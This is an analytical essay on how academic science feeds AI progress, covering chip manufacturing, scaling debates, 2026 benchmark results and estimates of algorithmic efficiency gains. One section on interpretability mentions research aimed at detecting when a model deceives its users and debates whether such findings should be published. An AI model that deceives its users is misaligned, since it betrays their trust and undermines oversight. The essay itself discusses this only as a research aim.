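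Extreme ultraviolet lithography took 36 years to get from Kinoshita's demonstration to the H100 chip. If every stage had gone 10% faster, the chip would have arrived about three years earlier. But much of that time went to engineering. To produce enough light, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and companies spent years making that reliable enough for a factory. Faster physics research at universities would not have shortened those years much.

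AI would not have stopped without EUV either. Nvidia's V100, which Yang and colleagues used for their experiments, came from a factory that did not need it. Manufacturers can also make finer patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has done. This costs more and wastes more chips, so EUV probably increased how much compute a given budget could buy, but scaling did not require it.

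Research under way now probably has to fit into factories that already exist or are being planned if it is to affect chips before 2035. A better light-sensitive coating for the silicon could do that. Optical links between chips could also matter, as could a more powerful generation of EUV machines, because companies are already developing both. Transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick are less certain. A new physical effect discovered in 2027 would have to go through the same long process as EUV, and would be very unlikely to reach the chips that train AI models by 2035.

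### Training researchers

Science also affects AI through the people it trains, even when nobody uses their findings. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University when he led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, though other researchers later corrected its advice on model size. He later co-founded Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki wrote a doctoral thesis on algorithms at Carnegie Mellon University, then co-wrote *Tensor Programs V* and became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Both applied skills from their scientific training to language models.

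The research on hyperparameters shows how closely academia and industry mix. Barkeshli, a physicist at the University of Maryland, also has a position at Meta's AI laboratory. Mlodozeniec, who was at the University of Cambridge, did his work on transferring hyperparameters as an intern at Apple. Zhou's team came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities. A company that hires from these groups benefits from years of training that others largely paid for.

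These examples show that university training matters to AI, but not how much faster AI would progress if science improved. Better peer review makes better use of existing scientists but does not necessarily train more of them. Larger research grants could pay for more doctoral students, but a student who started in 2027 would usually finish around 2032. Grants that made university careers more attractive could even keep some researchers away from AI companies for a while.

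The leading AI laboratories can recruit mathematicians, physicists and programmers from all over the world, and they need only a small fraction of them. Unusually capable researchers are much harder to find, though, and a few of them may matter more than hundreds of others. If better science education produced even a handful more people like Kaplan, their effect on AI could be out of proportion to their number. But it is hard to say whether the next such person would have gone into AI research without the extra funding.

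### Discoveries nobody planned for AI

Two developments can matter far more together than apart. Clancy gave the example of digitised text and video-game chips, telling 80,000 Hours that the combination "probably" accelerated language models. Either would have been much less useful for these models without the other.

Businesses supplied most of the money for the web and graphics chips, but publicly supported science contributed to both. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that researchers could share information. Graphics chips became much easier to use for other calculations after Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford University, developed a programming language for such work. He then joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, the software that researchers later used to train neural networks on its chips.

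A sceptic can answer that neither case depended on a new scientific finding. Berners-Lee and Buck built useful tools, and companies might well have built similar ones a little later. The web also took about three decades to become the training data for GPT-3. If AGI is ten years away, a discovery made today that takes thirty years to become useful will come too late.

Clancy mentions an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought it impossible to separate harmful from harmless technologies over more than five to ten years. If he was right, a funder cannot be confident that improving science across the board will leave AI unaffected over a longer period. But the effect could be large or small. AI companies now spend heavily on the chips and data they need, so they depend less on another industry happening to supply them.

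### Studying trained networks

Interpretability researchers also study networks after training, much as a biologist might study an organism, to try to work out what the parts do. Many of them want to make AI safer, for example by detecting when a model is deceiving its users. But understanding a network better can also help people build a more capable one.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a study of "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. Later that year, a Stanford-led group was trying to build language models that relied less on attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. The group turned the ability to continue patterns into a simple test, found that existing alternatives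 to attention did badly on it, and designed a component called H3 that could pass. H3 was a step towards Mamba, a design that some developers now combine with the transformer.

Another example is a 2023 finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Meta that language models often give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, even when that token is unimportant. A model's attention across all tokens has to add up to one, so it must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include an adjustment that lets part of the network give little attention to any token. OpenAI compared this adjustment to the 2023 finding and to an earlier proposal for changing the attention formula.

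These cases show that studying trained networks can influence their design within a few years, but not that the influence on capabilities has been large. H3 also drew on many years of work on other mathematical models of sequences, and the transformer remains the main design. OpenAI might have found its adjustment by trying different versions of attention and keeping the one that worked best. As Nguyen points out, scaling has also reduced the need for explanation, because improving an AI system no longer always requires a better algorithm.

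Safety researchers disagree about what this means for publishing their work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that successful interpretability research could help people build more powerful systems before they knew how to make them safe. He thought researchers should be prepared to keep such results private. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued the same year that no single rule fits every result. They recommended weighing a finding's potential to increase capabilities against its benefit to safety and, when that potential is high, showing the finding to a small group of trusted people first.

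Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a result and safety researchers elsewhere from building on it. It may do little to slow AI if the companies are already studying the same models, since they can find many of the same things themselves. The argument for secrecy is strongest when a result points directly to a better way of training a model and gives little help in making one safe. A method that only detects deception has much less potential to speed up AI, though developers might also use it to make a model more reliable and so more useful.

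### Which effects could come in time

If AGI arrives within five years, the research most likely to affect its date is research on neural networks themselves, which can be put to use quickly. Yang and Hu published the theory behind µP by 2021, and they and their colleagues turned it into a practical method in 2022. OpenAI adjusted attention two years after the study of where models direct it. Experienced researchers who move to an AI company can also make a difference quickly, but new researchers usually take five to ten years from the start of a doctorate to produce influential work. New physics generally takes decades to reach a chip factory, and the example of the web suggests that most unplanned spillovers take as long. A funder who improves science as a whole would mostly speed up these slower contributions, while companies already do much of the research that could matter within five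 years.

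## The case that scaling must give way to something new

Better tuning rules and cheaper chips improve a method that already works, but they would not be enough if that method cannot reach AGI at a price companies can pay. Progress toward AGI would then have to wait for basic research on how machines learn.

### Learning as people do

Ilya Sutskever helped create both the deep learning boom and the scaling that followed. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold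 increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

Sutskever's main reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that does well on hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

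Amodei's answer to a similar puzzle was that pre-training may do part of what evolution did for the brain. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how easily people learn to see and move, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. That doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and planning a route. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

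Another difference is continual learning. After developers release a model, its weights stay the same, though it can use new information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A new employee, by contrast, keeps getting better at the job for years. Sutskever imagines a successful system as a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between about 2030 and 2045.

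He told Patel that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". He later clarified that scaling would not stall and would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This view is hard to test because he, too, expects scaling to improve results.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram, Tsvi argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that people have found only a few of them, and that evolution found the rest by trying a vast number of designs over a very long time. He also says that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas language models get their concepts from what people have written.

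Abram agreed that the models of the time did badly on new problems and needed far more data than people, but he doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. By slightly changing the models' design and training them on the same text more times, researchers have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learned from far more text, so transformers can learn from much less data than they usually do. But a child who has heard the same number of words understands far more than GPT-2 did, so most of the gap between models and people remains.

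Abram also pointed out that researchers can keep trying until something works, and don't have to foresee every obstacle. They may not need to remove every weakness themselves if AI becomes good enough to help with the research.

### World models and symbols

Yann LeCun's doubts are about text. In September 2026 the French business magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In talks he often compares their data with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which gives

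16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

In four years of looking around, a child takes in about as much data as all the text used to train a very large language model. The comparison has a weakness, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. Also, people blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so visual data cannot be essential.

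Learning from video is harder than learning from text. A language model can give a probability to every token that might come next, because there are only about a hundred thousand. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of the differences between them are unimportant, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each frame into a shorter description and predicts the next description instead of the next frame. If the training works, the description will include a car slowing down at a red light and leave out the leaves. LeCun hopes that such a system will learn a "world model" that it can use to plan. He developed the idea at Meta and left to start a company based on it.

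Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In one of his early experiments, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end, because it had never seen a number that ended in 1. A person would have understood that the rule was to copy. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of symbolic AI.

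A current language model could avoid this mistake by writing a short program that copies the number. Marcus regards such tools as support for his view, because a program is a symbolic system. But if giving a language model a programming tool is enough, companies have already made the change he asked for while continuing to scale. He evidently thinks more is needed, since the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that he did not accept that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

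### How many researchers agree

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. In a survey included in the report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The 475 respondents were mostly academics. They were volunteers and could choose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may describe a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. Academics also have some reason to hope the field needs new ideas, just as Amodei and Altman have reason to hope it needs more compute.

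Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean only larger pre-training runs could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected reinforcement learning added to those runs to produce AGI. Reasoning models were very new at the time, and respondents could not have known how much the models would improve over the following 18 months.

### Tests of novelty in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether scaled-up models can only repeat what they have practised. If so, they should fail at tasks they have never seen. The test puts a model into small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim by exploring, and then win. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest-scoring leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July,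 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The foundation does not publish the games behind these figures, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. The figures are strong evidence that systems built this way can work out unfamiliar tasks, at least short, self-contained ones. The improvement also took only six months, which leaves very little time for a new university finding to have caused it.

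However, the score does not account for a model's earlier practice. Developers can train a model on the public games and on thousands of similar ones they make up. A model that needed a million practice games before it could learn a new one quickly would pass the test and still resemble Sutskever's first student.

The foundation also tested Astra with different software around the model, which used OpenAI's features for managing the context window, and the score rose to 99.9%. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time. The higher score suggests that many of Astra's failures in the standard test came from losing track of what it had already learned, and that good notes can replace continual learning in a short game. It is less clear that notes could do the same in a job that takes years to master.

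Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, show a similar pattern. The best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors throughout FrontierMath in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

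In the 2025 debate, Abram found that language models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly new. This no longer describes the best models fairly. But FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and the models did not choose them. OpenAI went beyond such problems in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had proofs that a computer had verified, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Even new proofs are little evidence that a model can learn from a few examples or improve through months of work in a field where nobody can check the answer quickly, which are the abilities Sutskever thinks are missing.

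### How new would it have to be?

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI. Alexander denies that this would make AGI distant, because it depends on how different the new paradigm would have to be. He lists the main discoveries that led to current models:

- 1950s: neural networks
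- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and large language models
- 2022: chatbots trained with human feedback
- 2024: models that reason at length before answering

AGI and today's models would probably share some of this history before diverging. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He thinks LeCun would keep deep learning but not the transformer, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

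To estimate how long this might take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

P = t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. The results depend heavily on the size of the advance.

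| Advance needed | Years since the last one | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as reasoning models | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | 16% | 38% |

Alexander also thinks a new method would catch up quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If scaling stopped working, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and then progress would resume where it had left off.

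Readers made several good objections in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One was that Lindy's Law bases a forecast on a single data point. Another was that the forecast depends on when you make it, since someone who used the rule in 2018 would have expected the next paradigm a year later. A defender answered that the rule is a reasonable starting point if you know nothing else. But we do know more, because Alexander had just listed earlier discoveries.

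One commenter suggested treating discoveries as random events with some average rate. Alexander's list contains two advances since 1967 at least as large as the transformer, or about one every 30 years. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. If we start counting just after deep learning in 2010, there has been one in 16 years, which raises the chance to about 17%. Alexander's estimate of 25% therefore looks somewhat high unless discoveries are speeding up. He thinks they are, because there are many more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them.

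Alexander assumes that the data centres will be ready for a new method, but one reader objected that investors might stop paying for them if scaling visibly failed. Another replied that scaling had seemed to stall in 2024 and investors had waited, and that people would want more data centres even for existing models. A third expected a gradual delay of six to twelve months, because companies could keep improving an old base model through post-training while they looked for a better one.

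The alternatives may not be ready either. One commenter noted that smaller companies cannot compete with the leaders on scale, so they have good reason to try unusual methods now. If one of these methods could already replace the transformer, somebody would probably have shown it. Another commenter cited the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people cannot be turned into a continual learner afterwards. If he is right, companies could use their existing chips for a new method but would have to redo much of the training. Others answered that reinforcement learning already goes beyond imitation, and that companies have little reason to offer continual learning while they replace their models every few months. Each customer's copy would learn different things and lose them at the next upgrade.

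### The origin of reasoning models

A funder also needs to know who would find the new method. Reasoning models are the most recent example of a new method. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024 and reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time.

OpenAI has not published the full training method, but Sutskever described the basic version to Patel. The model may write thousands of steps before answering a problem. A grader scores only the answer, and training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. Suppose the model tries one problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, for an average score of 0.25. In a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and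 each wrong one gets −0.25, before some rescaling. The model gradually learns to check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck, because attempts that do so succeed more often.

Most of the parts were already public. In 1992, Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published the basic mathematics for rewarding successful attempts. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that large language models did much better at arithmetic if the prompt included examples with written-out steps. A few months later, a group from Stanford and Google had a model write its own reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had built poker programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. He has said that letting one of them think for 20 seconds helped as much as a 100,000-fold increase in its size and training.

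OpenAI's contribution was to make this work at a large scale with a strong language model, and to show that performance kept improving with more compute for training and for thinking. DeepSeek, which had the advantage of knowing this could be done, published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after the first version of o1.

That same month, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced a small version for less than $30. They took models that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and given away, and trained them further on a number puzzle. Models with about 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search for a solution and check it, while one with 0.5 billion mostly guessed. A university could afford the experiment, but the experiment needed a base model that only a company was likely to pay for, and it probably would not have worked at all in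 2019.

Alexander lists reasoning models separately, and Abram calls them one of two "pivots" that persuaded him companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. Reasoning models fall within the middle definition of the scaling paradigm because they are still transformers that developers improve with compute, data and reinforcement learning. Sutskever describes a transition from one type of scaling to another, but adds that he would not even call the second type scaling.

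Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm matters less to the funder than how they were developed. If they were a new paradigm, a company found it using public research that was mostly two or more years old. If they were not, the old paradigm had much more room for improvement than many people expected. Either way, faster university research in 2023 would not have made o1 arrive much sooner. Faster research before 2022 might have, but the method also couldn't work until language models were good enough to learn from their own attempts.

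### Universities or companies?

The next method may be further from current practice than o1 was. Sutskever says that testing a new idea often takes little compute, which seems to favour universities. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he thinks is equivalent to about two of today's. He believes ideas are now scarcer than compute, and that scaling led everybody to work on the same thing. Alexander also thinks the leading companies will not risk switching to a new method while the old one still works. That would leave an opening for researchers who do not have to release a better model every few months.

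Patel answered that the transformer became important only as people tested it at larger scales. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas may not be able to tell which will still work in a model a thousand times larger. A university could therefore publish the right idea, only for it to be ignored until a company tested it on a large machine. The date of that test would then matter more than the date of publication.

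Investors have also noticed the gap. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies that together raised $23 billion in about two years. Fewer than 35% had a product on sale. SSI is one of the best funded, and it had released nothing when Nvidia agreed to invest in it in July 2026. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that the deal should increase SSI's capacity for training models about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a rumour that SSI's model could update its weights while reading, but Sutskever had not confirmed it.

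Both Sutskever and LeCun believe the field needs new ideas, and both chose to pursue theirs in companies. Companies can pay more and can get a large computer when an idea starts to work, but they also keep secrets. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people generalise so well but could not discuss them freely, and only slightly more than half of the new research companies on The Economist's list have published any code. If one company finds part of the answer and a rival has the other part, it may take years for anyone to put them together. Universities usually publish, so a partial answer found there could help every company at once.

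Faster academic science would therefore matter most if the missing method needs several discoveries, as Tsvi believes, and different groups have to build on each other's work. If it needs only one discovery, and that discovery is as close to existing systems as o1 was, a company will probably find it first.

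## What measured progress is made of

Sutskever thinks AI needs another large idea, while Amodei thinks clever methods matter much less than compute and data. The history of language models gives some evidence about this. Researchers have tried to work out how much of the models' improvement since 2012 came from extra compute, how much from a few big changes of method, and how much from the small changes that engineers make every year. If small changes supplied most of the gains, describing AI progress as steady applied work is about right, but if a few big changes did, their origins matter much more.

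### Measuring a better method in compute

The usual unit of progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C / f(C) to reach the same level, the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 10^20 arithmetic operations and the new one takes 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4.

The gain from a new method may depend on C, the amount of compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a method's error falls along a roughly straight line as compute increases. If the lines for two methods are parallel, the new one saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so a single number describes the saving. If the new method's line is steeper, its advantage grows with the size of the training run, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. The formula E = C × A assumes parallel lines, because A is the same for small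 and large runs.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which showed how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which the size of the model and the amount of data both become more effective every year:

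N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are again the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Y is the year of publication, and Y₀ is a reference year. Better methods make a model perform as if it were larger and had more data, at constant rates a and b.

According to this fit, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of around 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, physical compute supplied a little under 60% of that growth (log 1,000,000 / log 22,000,000,000 ≈ 0.58).

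Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training data, since both let a model reach the same error with fewer examples.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a deeper problem. The fit assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. In fact, methods differ, and a laboratory can test its own in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the fit overstates the effect of data and understates progress in methods. If better methods lead laboratories to use less data, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case or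 93% in the second.

Whitfill also found a hint that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent that describes how error falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Correcting the growth rate by that much would reduce the 22,000-fold improvement over the decade to its ninth root, or about threefold. Whitfill presents this as a very rough first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. But Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection was potentially devastating.

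### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments at MIT for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and have since revised their figures. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern model with an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

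| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of a simpler algorithm | 1.67 |
| A newer way of telling the model where each token is in the text | 1.44 |
| A newer rule for how strongly each unit responds to its inputs | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate during training | less than 1.05 |

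These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than the separate gains imply. A 2017-style transformer differs from the modern one in four of these respects (all but the training algorithm). If the four separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues changed all four at once, it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

They found the same pattern when they went further back, to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running memory of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured only 7.9 times.

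A likely reason is that engineers adjust the parts of a system to one another. A 1908 engine might hurt a modern car's performance more than it limited the car it was built for, so an experiment that swaps one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues then used other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test well at this size. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, at most 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

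### A lead that grows with compute

To find the missing gains, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a line to each:

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's error above 1.9, but only 14% of the LSTM's. To keep up with a tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, an LSTM would need 10^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 24 times as much compute as it had before. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

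The transformer's lead was 7.9-fold at the error level Gundlach and colleagues used for the ablations, and 29-fold at the lower error larger runs reached. Extrapolating to the amount of compute developers used in 2017 gives a lead of about 77-fold. The newer components hardly affected the slope. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so almost all the difference in slope came from the original switch to the transformer.

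### Correcting the Kaplan scaling law

The compute for a training run, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. With a fixed budget, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less data. In 2020, Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on the size of the model, with N proportional to C^0.73 and D to C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data.

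In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally as compute increases, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that did better than the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same compute on much less text.

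Later researchers traced the mistake to three features of the 2020 experiments. The models were small, and the team left the embedding table out of its parameter count, which matters a great deal at that size. The team also used the same warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, for runs of every length.

The two recommendations roughly agree at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger ones, so the benefit of the correction also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.8 at 10^21 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

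### Dividing up the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, although the largest models used far more. At their 2023 figure, they can account for a total gain of about 3,360.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, scaled as Kaplan advised | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
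| Mixture of experts and all the small changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together give a gain of about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7), out of a total of 3,360-fold. On a log scale, these two scale-dependent improvements account for about 88% of the gain (ln 1,300 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88).

These shares are again in logarithms, because the logarithms of the factors add up to the logarithm of the total. Shares can't be based on how much the 3,360 would fall without each improvement. It would fall by 73% without the Chinchilla correction, by 62% without the small changes, and by more than 99% without the transformer, and those losses add up to well over 200%. When progress is exponential, logarithmic shares also correspond to shares of time, so an improvement with 16% of the logarithm equals the progress made in 16% of the years it took to make all the gains.

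A small share of progress on a logarithmic scale can still be worth a lot of money. A company that had missed every small change would have to pay for 2.6 times as much compute to train the same model.

Ho and colleagues had given the transformer a much smaller role. They estimated its gain at about 7 (confidence interval 3.3 to 46), or about 20% of all progress in methods. But the way they modelled the transformer let its advantage grow only slightly with compute, from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether the advantage grows with compute, and only Gundlach and colleagues tested that directly.

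### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, using less than 10^18 operations per run. They then extended the fitted lines by four or five factors of ten, a distance over which a small error in slope becomes very large. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, even if the measurements at 10^16 operations were exactly right. An earlier version of the analysis gave a total of 6,930. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain throughout this range, so the conclusion that large improvements dominate is less sensitive to these errors than the total is.

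The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anybody has tried as hard with LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM could reduce the transformer's lead or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought a simpler training algorithm was much worse than Adam for transformers, until they found settings that made the difference very small.

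Even if Gundlach and colleagues' figures are right, a factor of about 6.5 remains between their total and the original 22,000. Some of it could come from many small changes that nobody has measured. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI beyond the human level, attributes progress in efficiency largely to incremental changes that build on one another. But if small changes made up the whole missing factor, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for ln 1,300 / ln 22,000 ≈ 72% of the gain on a log scale.

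Scale dependence also makes it harder to say how fast methods are improving. Imagine a company that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with an ordinary transformer, because that gain stays at about a factor of 2. The apparent progress comes entirely from using more compute on the same design.

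A company that could not increase its compute would have benefited much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the part of the gain that does not depend on scale, about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, is about 9% a year.

Better methods may still help without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that this may be because compute was growing. Researchers who expect a budget ten times larger next year have good reason to look for methods that suit it. With a fixed budget, they might have found more methods that work without extra compute, because they would have been looking for them.

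### The pace since 2023

Progress in methods seems to have remained fast, but estimates of its pace vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single scale of capability. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead looked at how quickly later developers matched an existing model with less compute, and his median was sixteenfold.

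| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, as later updated | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's personal guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Scher's figure is higher partly because catching up can be easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The developer of the small model saves compute, but somebody had to train the large one first.

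These comparisons also rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. To show how unreliable such figures can be, Ho points out that at that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

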